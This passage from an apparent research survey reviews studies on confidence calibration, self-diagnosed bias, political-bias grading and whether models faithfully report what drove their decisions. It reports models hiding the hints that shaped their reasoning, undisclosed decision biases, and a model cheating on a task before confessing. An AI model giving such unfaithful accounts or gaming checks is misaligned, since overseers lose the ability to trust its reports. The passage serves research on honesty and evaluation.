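The margin is not a proper scoring rule, since confidences of 1 and 0 would maximise it whatever the true chances were. But the probe is trained separately with cross-entropy, which does favour accurate probabilities. The margin only encourages the model to reason in a way that makes good and bad progress easy to tell apart.

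On the five mathematics benchmarks, RLCM had an average ECE of 0.091, against 0.130 for RLVR, at nearly the same accuracy (61.8% and 62.1%). To find the cause of the gain, Wang and colleagues combined the same probe with other rewards. On AIME 2024, a Brier penalty on the final confidence gave an ECE of 0.224, a Brier penalty at intermediate points gave 0.064 and the margin gave 0.061. On AIME 2025, the figures were 0.317, 0.171 and 0.123, in the same order. So judging intermediate steps accounts for most of the improvement, and the margin accounts for a smaller part.

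In the same study, RLCR had an average ECE of 0.189, which was worse than RLVR's. The two scores are not directly comparable, because RLCR's confidence came from the model's text and RLVR's from a probe. Written confidences also cluster at a few round numbers. Still, the result suggests that RLCR's success on HotpotQA may not carry over to long reasoning about hard mathematics. When Wang and colleagues varied the weight of the Brier penalty, they found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The proof for RLCR describes the best possible outcome, which training may not reach.

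### Several answers and plain words

A single confidence score also doesn't show which other answers the model considers plausible. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., March 2026) extends RLCR to several answers. The model reasons once and then lists, for example, tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. If only one answer can be correct, an additional rule keeps the confidences from adding up to more than 100%.

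Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to list three answers and compared it with an RLCR model run three times. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the list contained the right answer 27% of the time, against 22% for the three separate runs, and needed about a third as many tokens. On medical diagnosis, the lists contained more correct conditions on average (0.77 against 0.65), but the first condition listed was right only 43% of the time, against 55% for a single answer from the RLCR model. A doctor looking for possibilities to rule out might prefer the list, but someone who reads only the first line would be worse off with it.

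Many users would rather read "I'm fairly sure" than "70%". Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe how LACIE, a method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, addresses this by training a model against a simulated listener. The model learns to prefer wording that leads the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. LACIE's reported AUROC on TriviaQA is 0.72, lower than Rewarding Doubt's 0.86, but LACIE trains the tone of the whole answer, which adding a number at the end doesn't change.

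### Does training expose a signal or create one?

If a model already has a usable internal signal of its uncertainty, reinforcement learning only has to teach it to express that signal in words. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing a model before and after training. It used the same reward as RLCR, which is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. On five sets of factual questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.357 to 0.036, and the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on confidence labels also reduced that share, to 7.3%, but it left ECE at 0.226 and lowered accuracy.

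Guo and colleagues then found that nearly all of the difference between the two models' predictions was at the digit that states the confidence, while the reasoning before it hardly changed. The geometry of the two models' activations at that position was also similar, scoring close to 1 in every layer on a scale where 1 means identical. They conclude that training sharpened a structure that was already there.

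Other experiments also suggest that models have information about whether their answers are correct before they are trained to express it. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3 8B's activations without changing the model. On TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC was 0.817, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.586 before reinforcement learning and 0.859 after. The probe thus achieved about 85% of the improvement using information already in the model. Damani and colleagues found that the probability their RLVR model assigned to its answer had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, even though its stated confidence was at chance.

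The evidence is weaker on whether reinforcement learning only exposes a signal the model already has. A similarity near 1 rules out a wholesale reorganisation but could miss changes in a few directions, which may be all that confidence needs. On medical and common-sense questions, the probe trained on trivia had AUROCs of only about 0.55, while the model trained with Rewarding Doubt reached about 0.65. Cohen and colleagues found separate uncertainty signals for different subjects, so reinforcement learning may also teach a model to combine them. A signal that exists before confidence training need not come entirely from pretraining, because instruction tuning may have strengthened it.

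Guo and colleagues also taught a model to write a special marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning, and this different kind of training did seem to create something new. A right answer earned a reward of 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Using the marker therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 57%. During this training, the activations in the later layers moved steadily away from those of the original model, although the parameters changed by about as much as in the other experiment.

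The share of wrong answers that carried the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain may come from better formatting, because the share of responses with a proper final answer rose from 59% to almost 100%.

So most of the information a model needs to state its confidence exists before reinforcement learning begins. This weakens the case for teaching models to express doubt during pretraining, but not the case for improving that information. Applying the same reward to checkpoints from different stages of pretraining would show more directly when the information becomes usable.

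### Small models and checkable answers

The models in these studies have about 2 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial systems. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models but lacked the computing power to test this. Larger models may be better at predicting their own errors, but also at exploiting flaws in a reward.

All the rewards also need a program that checks whether answers are right, and the model learns to state the probability that this program will accept its answer. If the program rejects a tenth of the right answers because of unusual wording, a model that is right 80% of the time gets the most reward by stating 72% confidence. This could happen in the HotpotQA experiments of Damani and colleagues, which required an exact match with the reference answer. In their mathematics experiments, they reduced the problem by keeping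 only questions with numerical answers, which are easy to check.

Even a perfect program leaves open how a model should respond when a question lacks necessary information. The model could say that the information is missing with 100% confidence, or guess with a confidence near zero. Tan and colleagues note that researchers have not settled which is better.

Longer texts contain many claims, some right and some wrong. Tan and colleagues mention work by Zhang and colleagues in which each sentence gets a confidence and a judge decides whether the sentence is true. For advice or a summary of a political dispute, the judge would have to be a person or another model. The stated confidence would then predict whether the judge approves, and would reflect any bias the judge has.

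## Can a model recognise bias in what it writes?

There is no set of correct answers about social bias that everyone accepts, and the earliest work on recognising it tried to do without one. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) asked base models whether a text had a named fault, a procedure it calls self-diagnosis. If self-diagnosis works, a model learns something about bias from pretraining alone.

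### A yes-or-no question

The prompt consists of the text in quotation marks, a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and the word "Answer:". The probabilities of the next word then give

p(threat) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 6% and "No" has 2%, the result is 75%. The formula leaves out the other 92%, which belongs to words that are not answers.

Schick and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of T5, a model pretrained to fill in missing words. GPT-2 generated the texts, and Perspective API, an automatic scorer of online comments, labelled them for six faults, including threats, swearing and attacks on someone's identity. For each fault, the researchers took the 10,000 texts with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.

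Accuracy rose with model size. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, was no better than chance on any of the six faults. The largest, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7%, and the 11-billion-parameter T5 averaged 87.3%. T5 was better at judging GPT-2's text than GPT-2 was, so "self" describes the procedure more than any special knowledge a model has of its own writing.

The test was easier than real use because it left out text with mid-range Perspective scores. Perspective also relies heavily on individual words and can miss subtler bias, so a model can match its scores and still fail to detect a politely worded stereotype.

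### From diagnosis to correction

Self-debiasing uses the same knowledge while the model is writing. The program puts a line such as "The following text contains a threat:" in front of the prompt, which deliberately encourages the fault, and looks for words that become more likely. For each possible next word w,

Δ(w) = p(w | prompt) − p(w | prompt with the added line)

If Δ is zero or positive, the program leaves the word's probability unchanged. If Δ is negative, it multiplies the probability by e^(λΔ) or 0.01, whichever is larger. It then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction.

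Suppose "idiot" has a probability of 4% after the original prompt and 10% after a line announcing rude language. Δ is then 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06. With λ at 50, the multiplier is e^(−3), or about 0.05, and the probability of "idiot" falls to about 0.2%. With λ at 10, it falls only to 2.2%. With λ at 100, the multiplier reaches its minimum of 0.01, and the probability falls to 0.04%.

Schick and colleagues tested this on prompts that tend to draw offensive text from GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The second column gives the average share of texts with each of the six faults. Perplexity is measured on ordinary Wikipedia text.

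| Strength (λ) | Texts with a fault | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |

Human raters also saw about half as many faults after the strongest correction (12.7% against 25.2%), and they found the text no less fluent. Perplexity rises partly because the method often suppresses harmless words. It can also miss rare harmful words, because Δ is an absolute difference. A word that goes from 0.01% to 0.1% becomes ten times as likely, yet even at λ = 100 it keeps about 91% of its original probability.

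Schick and colleagues tested models on pairs of sentences in which one was more stereotyped than the other. RoBERTa, which was trained partly on web text, improved more than two BERT models trained on Wikipedia and books. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa recognised biased text better because it had seen more of it. This fits Maini and colleagues' finding that removing all unsafe text from pretraining made a model worse at refusing harmful requests.

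### Ordinary comments are harder

*Analyzing the Limits of Self-Supervision in Handling Bias in Language* (Bauer, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) reports much worse results with GPT-Neo, a base model about the size of GPT-2 XL. On 1,209 Reddit comments that people had labelled, GPT-Neo was right 42.1% of the time when asked whether a comment contained bias. Its best result, with 20 worked examples in the prompt and no question, was 53.0%, compared with 51% for always answering "No".

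Model size cannot explain the gap. Bauer and colleagues point to the comments they used, which were written by people and had not been selected by a classifier for being extreme. They also asked about "bias" in general, while Schick and colleagues described each fault. They treated any probability above 50% as a "Yes", whereas Schick and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the cut-off. A model that leans towards one answer scores badly with a fixed cut-off even if it ranks the texts sensibly.

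Bauer and colleagues then gave the model harder tasks:

- Naming the kind of bias. Without examples, GPT-Neo never correctly named age, disability, ethnicity, nationality or sexuality. On political affiliation, some prompts scored above 80% and others below 10%. Every prompt in the high group used the word "bias", and every one in the low group used "toxicity".
- Extracting the biased words. With examples, the overlap with the words that people had marked was about 50%.
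- Rephrasing them. The models often replaced a slur but kept the insult. Their best overlap with human rewrites was 31%, while copying the original unchanged would have scored 50%.

### False alarms and evasive answers

Chat models detect more bias than GPT-Neo did, but mainly because they label almost everything as biased. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one, a woman and a man have both missed a lot of work, and the question is whose job is suffering because of family obligations. With no further information, "the woman" is a stereotyped guess. A second version adds that the man's child needs extra care, which makes "the man" the correct answer.

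The researchers showed models both kinds of answer and asked whether the context and response contained bias. On questions about physical appearance, the models said "Yes" at these rates:

| Model | Stereotyped guess | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 90.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.2% | 78.9% |

With equal numbers of each kind, these rates give accuracies of 51%, 52% and 55%. The wording of the question again affected the results. With one alternative wording, GPT-3.5's false alarm rate fell to 59.5%, and it still caught just as many stereotyped guesses. Some of the alarms may also have been about the passage rather than the answer, since the question covered both together.

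A model that labels everything as biased gives evasive answers when a prompt tells it to avoid bias. Yang and colleagues tried several such prompts, and the next table shows one that asks for "the answer that does not contain bias". The correct choice is "unknown" when the passage is unclear and one of the other options when it is clear.

| Model and prompt | Correct, unclear passages | Correct, clear passages | "Unknown", clear passages |
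|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, ordinary | 44.9% | 44.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama 2, avoid bias | 57.7% | 33.3% | 42.4% |
| Mistral, ordinary | 35.9% | 77.3% | 13.4% |
| Mistral, avoid bias | 90.0% | 17.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5, ordinary | 78.6% | 89.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5, avoid bias | 93.2% | 52.7% | 44.5% |

Mistral's correct answers to clear questions fell by more than three-quarters. But its bias score on those questions improved from 4.7 to 3.1 (zero is ideal), because the benchmark leaves "unknown" answers out of that score. The only exception to the losses came when the researchers had Llama 2 answer first and then asked it to remove any bias, which raised its accuracy on clear passages to 55.1%.

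These models are old. Yang and colleagues also tested three newer ones, including Mistral Small 24B, on a different set of questions, and the prompts mostly made them choose "cannot answer" more often too. But declining is the best response to those questions, so the result doesn't show that the prompts have the same drawback in newer models.

### Models that grade political bias

In late 2025, two large developers published tests in which a model grades the replies. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". The grading model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

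The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower (less biased) than GPT-4o and o3, which scored 0.107 and 0.138. All the models showed the most bias on emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones. OpenAI estimates that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users show signs of political bias, but most replies have nothing to do with politics. If one in a thousand did, 0.01% of all replies would be 10% of the political ones.

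Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models by giving them the same task from two opposing sides, such as an essay for each party's healthcare policy. A grader then checks whether both replies show similar depth, engagement and evidence. Over 1,350 pairs, even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The Claude models ran with a standing instruction to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none, so the scores do not isolate the effect of training.

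Both tests are partly circular because each grader was also one of the models under test. OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking, and Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model classifies a loaded phrase as neutral, it will use the phrase when it writes and fail to flag it when it grades. Training against such a grader would then reinforce the error.

Anthropic checked for this by regrading a sample with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. Two graders that each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree on 82% of them, so the 92% is less impressive than it sounds. It is more reassuring that Anthropic's grader placed two competitors' models above its own.

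### Do models prefer their own family's text?

Comparing a judge's scores for its own model family with its scores for others is a misleading way to measure bias, because its family may write better or worse than the others. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open models judged one another's replies to general requests. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's replies 62.0% support and other families' replies about 46%, an apparent preference of 16 points. But the other three judges also rated Qwen highly, at 54.4%, so the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 7.6 points compared with them. The Yi judge seemed impartial, giving Yi's replies 49.7%, but the other judges gave them only 42.1%, so its preference was also 7.6 points.

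By this measure, judges from all four families favoured their own family's replies, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Adding human judgements of quality to the analysis did not shrink the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it. Judges typically gave the tokens in their own family's replies a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for tokens in other families' replies, and adjusting for this removed 61% of the effect. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity is the cause.

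Other results are less uniform. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured self-preference of +3.8% for Gemma and +2.6% for Llama, but −2.8% for Qwen. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own text too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. In *UDA* (2025), self-preference on one benchmark ranged from −38% to +90%.

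None of these figures is about politics, so they cannot be used to correct the scores from OpenAI or Anthropic. But only three points separate the top four models in Anthropic's ranking, so a small preference in the grader could reorder them.

A developer can at least choose an outside judge. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which compares replies about different countries in international conflicts, uses Claude Opus 4.5 as its judge and tests no Anthropic models. A second judge from another family rescored every pair, both judges rescored some pairs with the countries' names hidden, and two people assessed 50 pairs blind. The two judges ranked the models consistently, and hiding the names made little difference.

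### A slant that the graders share

An outside grader doesn't help if all graders learned the same slant from similar text. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) checked three judges from different companies on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). On average, they scored a clearly left-leaning reply at 50.1, a clearly right-leaning one at −62.3 and one written to be balanced at 15.5, with little difference between judges. The balanced reply's offset from zero could come from the judges, the list of values they scored or the reply itself, and we can't tell which from their agreement. The offset also affects how to read the main results. Claude's average of 24.8 is well to the left of zero but only about 9 points to the left of the balanced reply.

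Evidence from outside the models also suggests that they lean left. Harrison (2025) reports for Stanford's business school that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' replies on contentious topics. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models with party votes in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, and found centre-left tendencies and a bias against right-conservative parties. Votes reliably show where parties stand, but they don't show that the middle of a parliament is neutral.

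### Why bias is harder to train than confidence

People often disagree about what counts as biased. In Schick and colleagues' study, annotators agreed only moderately about faults in a text (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that people struggle to score single replies consistently, though a model judge's scores followed the overall trend in theirs. Disagreement remained even after averaging in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), where the average of three model judges correlated with the average of three people at 0.63 on political stance.

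Training on such labels would teach a model to predict how these annotators judge a text. If 40% of them call it biased, a proper scoring rule rewards the model for predicting 40%, but a different group would make a different number correct. Labels from model judges also depend on which judge is used. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), all the model judges rated Grokipedia as more biased, but they differed widely in how often they called an article neutral.

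A bias that runs evenly through the corpus is harder still to detect. In the translation corpus where the masculine form of "engineer" was 75 times as common as the feminine, a model that perfectly matched the text would choose the masculine 98.7% of the time. Its uncertainty would not signal a problem, and the choice would look like normal German. The corpus may also contain criticism of such habits, so a model can learn to describe the bias, but to detect it the model has to apply that description to text that seems ordinary.

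### Swapping the group

Bias can be measured if it is defined more narrowly, as a difference between replies when only the group mentioned in the prompt changes. Suppose a model writes 100 reference letters for Thomas and 100 for Anna, who have identical qualifications, and mentions leadership in 62 of his and 41 of hers. The gap is 21 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

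The developer could also ask the model beforehand how likely it is to favour Thomas in this way, and score the prediction with the Brier rule. The label would then come from the model's own behaviour, as it does in confidence training. Training on many such comparisons could teach a model to predict this one kind of bias in itself, without people having to vote on what bias means.

Developers already train towards definitions like this. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that fit written traits, one of which is that readers should not be able to identify the model as conservative or liberal. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) builds on Anthropic's paired prompts and fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on articles labelled with their editorial slant. The hypothesis is that the label "UNBIASED" will later elicit more even-handed text. These labels are similar to the "good" and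 "bad" marks that Korbak and colleagues used in pretraining.

A swap test still depends on someone's judgement about what to swap and what to count. A model that insults two groups equally passes. Political sides also can't be swapped as freely as Thomas and Anna, because the evidence on a factual question may favour one side, and equally strong essays for both would then misrepresent the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. A model can also pass by giving both sides the same empty reply, much as Mistral improved its bias score by answering "unknown", so Anthropic counts refusals separately.

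## Can a model be trained to report what biased its decision?

A swap test detects a bias from outside the model. Many models also explain their decisions, and users would not need the test if those explanations named the bias. But an explanation is just more generated text, and ordinary training does not reward a model for naming the real cause of a decision.

Miles Turpin and colleagues published the standard demonstration in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added text to a question to suggest a particular wrong answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that this significantly shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention the suggestion. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) raises the same concern about models that reason at length before answering. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*,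 some of these models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while relying on a hint.

### Changing one factor at a time

A faithful self-report names the factors that drove a decision. To check a self-report, a tester runs a swap test on a single factor. If the two versions lead to different decisions, the tester checks whether the explanations mention that factor.

Suppose a model decides on 1,000 loan applications, and a tester changes three factors, one at a time. The numbers are invented.

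| Factor | Approved only in the first version | Approved only in the second version | Changed decisions whose explanations cite the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt or high debt | 310 | 10 | 95% |
| Minority or majority religion | 90 | 50 | 12% |
| Long or short time at current address | 31 | 29 | 60% |

Models often choose their words partly at random, so some decisions change by chance. Chance changes should be about equally common in both directions, and McNemar's test measures how far the two counts b and c depart from that:

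(b − c)² / (b + c)

The result is 281 for debt, 11.4 for religion and 0.07 for time at the address. With three factors, a threshold of about 5.7 keeps the risk of any false alarm below 5%. Debt and religion therefore both influence the model. Belonging to a minority religion raises the approval rate by (90 − 50)/1,000, or 4 percentage points.

The model's explanations accurately report the influence of debt but usually omit that of religion. They also cite time at the address, which has no measurable effect on the decision. A tester who looked only for omissions would miss that error.

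An explanation that omits one factor can still be accurate about the others. The model may really have weighed the applicant's debt, with religion changing the decision only in close cases. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. But the omitted factor may be the one that matters most to an applicant or an auditor.

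### Finding biases nobody thought to test

A tester has to think of a factor before changing it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates that step. A language model reads 30 sample applications, proposes factors that might matter and writes the paired versions. Another model discards pairs that differ in more than the intended factor. The method then tests each remaining factor on increasing numbers of applications. It reports a factor as an undisclosed bias if McNemar's test is significant and the explanations cite the factor in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed.

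Arcuschin and colleagues ran this on seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, using hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion. Its explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical financial details, the applicant's debt was an insurmountable concern in one explanation and was outweighed by his creditworthiness in the other.

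Most of the undisclosed biases shifted decisions by 2 to 6 percentage points. Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority-associated group. The program also found biases that earlier researchers had not looked for, such as a preference for formally written loan applications in two Gemma models. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave the user to judge whether a factor should affect the decision.

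To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The program detected 85% of the secret biases and never flagged an open one as secret. The individual findings are less certain, because about a third of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero.

The program found the fewest undisclosed biases in Grok 4.1 Fast, which often comments on applicants' backgrounds. But a model can pass this test without being faithful, because the program counts a factor as cited even when the model dismisses it. In its loan decisions, Grok noted demographic details and called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail does change the decision, that explanation is wrong, but the program will not flag it.

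QwQ-32B learned to reason through RLVR, but on loan decisions it still had as many undisclosed biases as a related model with only instruction tuning.

### Random preferences with known weights

These tests show what models mention without prompting. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether a model can accurately describe the factors in its decisions when asked. The researchers knew the models' preferences exactly because they had instilled them.

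Each of 100 invented shoppers, such as a Macbeth who is choosing a flat, has five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the product. The shopper multiplies each attribute's value by its weight and picks the option with the higher total. Suppose there are only two attributes, and Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area. On scales from 0 to 1, a flat with a ceiling height of 0.9 and a floor area of 0.5 scores 72 − 20 = 52. A flat with a ceiling height of 0.4 and a floor area of 0.1 scores 32 − 4 = 28, so he picks the first flat.

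The experiment had four steps.

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper. The weights never appeared in the training data.
2. They had the models make new choices, and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. These matched the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.
3. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.
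4. They fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

The researchers also asked the models about 100 shoppers whose choices were not in the training data. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and those behind their choices.

| Decisions and stage of training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
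|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, after learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after self-report training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New shoppers, before self-report training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New shoppers, after self-report training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own weights is about 0.80. Fifty example reports were enough to bring the models close to that level, at least for choices with five known attributes.

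### Why the replication was less consistent

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first part of this experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models only on choices, never on reports. They call the correlation between the actual and reported weights "faithfulness", and the correlation between the actual and intended weights "decision performance".

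Models of every size learned to choose well, with a decision performance of around 0.9. But the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up with negative faithfulness, which means that a model that reported a preference for high ceilings, for example, was more likely to be avoiding them. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. Only the 32-billion-parameter model showed signs of reporting its new preferences correctly.

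After some tuning of the training settings, the 32-billion-parameter model clearly learned to describe its preferences without seeing any example reports, but this ability appeared late. At checkpoint 1,000, decision performance was already 0.82, while faithfulness was about 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83.

That figure shows what is possible more than typical, because the researchers chose the settings from 15 random draws partly for their faithfulness. In Google's Gemma 4 family, only some runs of the 31-billion-parameter model reached a faithfulness of 0.8 or more. The other runs that learned to choose well stayed at 0.3 or below. Gemma 4 also did not show the delay. In each run, either both measures rose together or faithfulness stayed low.

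Whether a model can report its preferences faithfully seems to depend on where in the network they are stored. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer, the faithful checkpoint lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the unfaithful one. They suspect that a model already has some mechanism for putting preferences into words, and that this mechanism can use only preferences stored early enough in the network. To test this, they took the 14-billion-parameter model, which could not report faithfully after normal training, and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports improved markedly. Training only the later layers didn't help.

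### Rewarding explanations that name the right factor

A developer usually wants a model to mention an important factor without a special question. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained for this with reinforcement learning. They insert some text into a question and compare the model's decisions with and without it. The reward is

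1 if the text changed the decision and the explanation mentions it

1 if the text did not change the decision and the explanation leaves it out

0 otherwise

In one illustration, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that he wants to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is added, its answer is that he wants to take credit. Training rewards an explanation of the second answer only if it mentions the secrecy. If "secretly" had not changed the answer, training would reward an explanation that left it out.

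As in confidence training, these labels are specific to the model and can become inaccurate as training changes it. Cheah and colleagues computed the labels only once, before training, and acknowledge this risk.

Their measure of success is the correlation between influence and mention over a whole dataset. Half of the insertions in each dataset changed the decision and half did not, so a model that mentions everything, or nothing, gains no advantage. If a model mentioned 80 of 100 influential insertions and 20 of 100 harmless ones, the correlation would be

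(80 × 80 − 20 × 20) / (100 × 100) = 0.60

They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on two kinds of insertion: a random word, and a hint in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C". The table compares the original models with models trained on the same kind of insertion.

| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets, before | Familiar datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
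|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama, hints | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, hints | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The training clearly worked on familiar datasets. On new ones, it carried over for hints but hardly at all for random words, which doesn't support the paper's claim of consistent generalisation. It also showed little sign of transferring from one kind of insertion to the other. The largest gain was a correlation of 0.178 for Llama, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which kind of insertion that model had trained on.

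The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final test used the trained model's decisions or the original model's. If it used the original model's, part of the improvement could come from the trained model describing its former behaviour accurately but its current behaviour less accurately.

Cheah and colleagues also tried fine-tuning models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For Qwen with random words inserted, the correlation on familiar data rose from 0.239 to 0.552. But the fine-tuned models still failed to mention the influential text when they had to explain a decision.

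### Could the models be guessing?

People sometimes explain a choice with a plausible reason without knowing the real one, and a model could do the same. For example, if most buyers like high ceilings, a model can report that it favors them too, and will often be right without any access to its own decision process.

Plunkett and colleagues' main experiment rules this out. The weights were random, so a shopper was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. The original models, which had the same common sense but had not learned the preferences, gave reports almost unrelated to the weights. The models also made choices and gave reports in separate conversations, so they could not infer the weights by looking back at their choices.

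Atkinson and colleagues' result for new shoppers is less secure. In that case, the models based their choices on ordinary ideas of what people like, so a report based on the same ideas would be fairly accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this is why all but their smallest Qwen3 model beat chance before any training on preferences. Self-report training may have improved the reports partly by teaching the models to express common-sense guesses on the right numerical scale.

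A useful control would be to have a second model guess the first model's weights. Studies of other kinds of self-knowledge have made similar comparisons, with mixed results. Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained to predict their own responses did so better than other models could. Song and colleagues found in 2025 that, for judgements about language, similarity between models explained most of a model's apparent advantage in predicting itself.

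Guessing could also explain part of Cheah and colleagues' results. When their models write an explanation, they can see both the hint and the decision. Since the hints always favour a wrong answer, a model could do well by mentioning the hint whenever the decision agrees with it. This rule would work on any dataset, which may be why training on hints carried over to new questions. No similar rule exists for random words. An explanation that follows the rule would still be useful to a reader, but the rule would not help with a subtler influence such as an applicant's religion.

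A model could report even random weights accurately without consulting its decision process. For example, training on Macbeth's choices might store his preferences twice, once for choosing and once for describing him. Atkinson and colleagues therefore looked for a shared cause of choices and reports. They built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, with one faithful and one unfaithful model in each pair, and estimated how much each trained component contributed to choices and to reports. The similarity between these two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, where 1 means the patterns are the same.

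They then ranked the components by their importance for one task and switched on only the most important ones for the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that faithful reports and choices partly depend on the same stored information. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't yet confirm that an individual model is faithful.

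### Confessions

All of these methods need a decision that a tester can repeat with one factor changed. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tests a broader form of self-report that doesn't have this requirement. After the model answers, it is asked for a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

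A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line. A model that cheats keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets a second reward for admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one example, the model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, then admitted in the confession that it had not complied.

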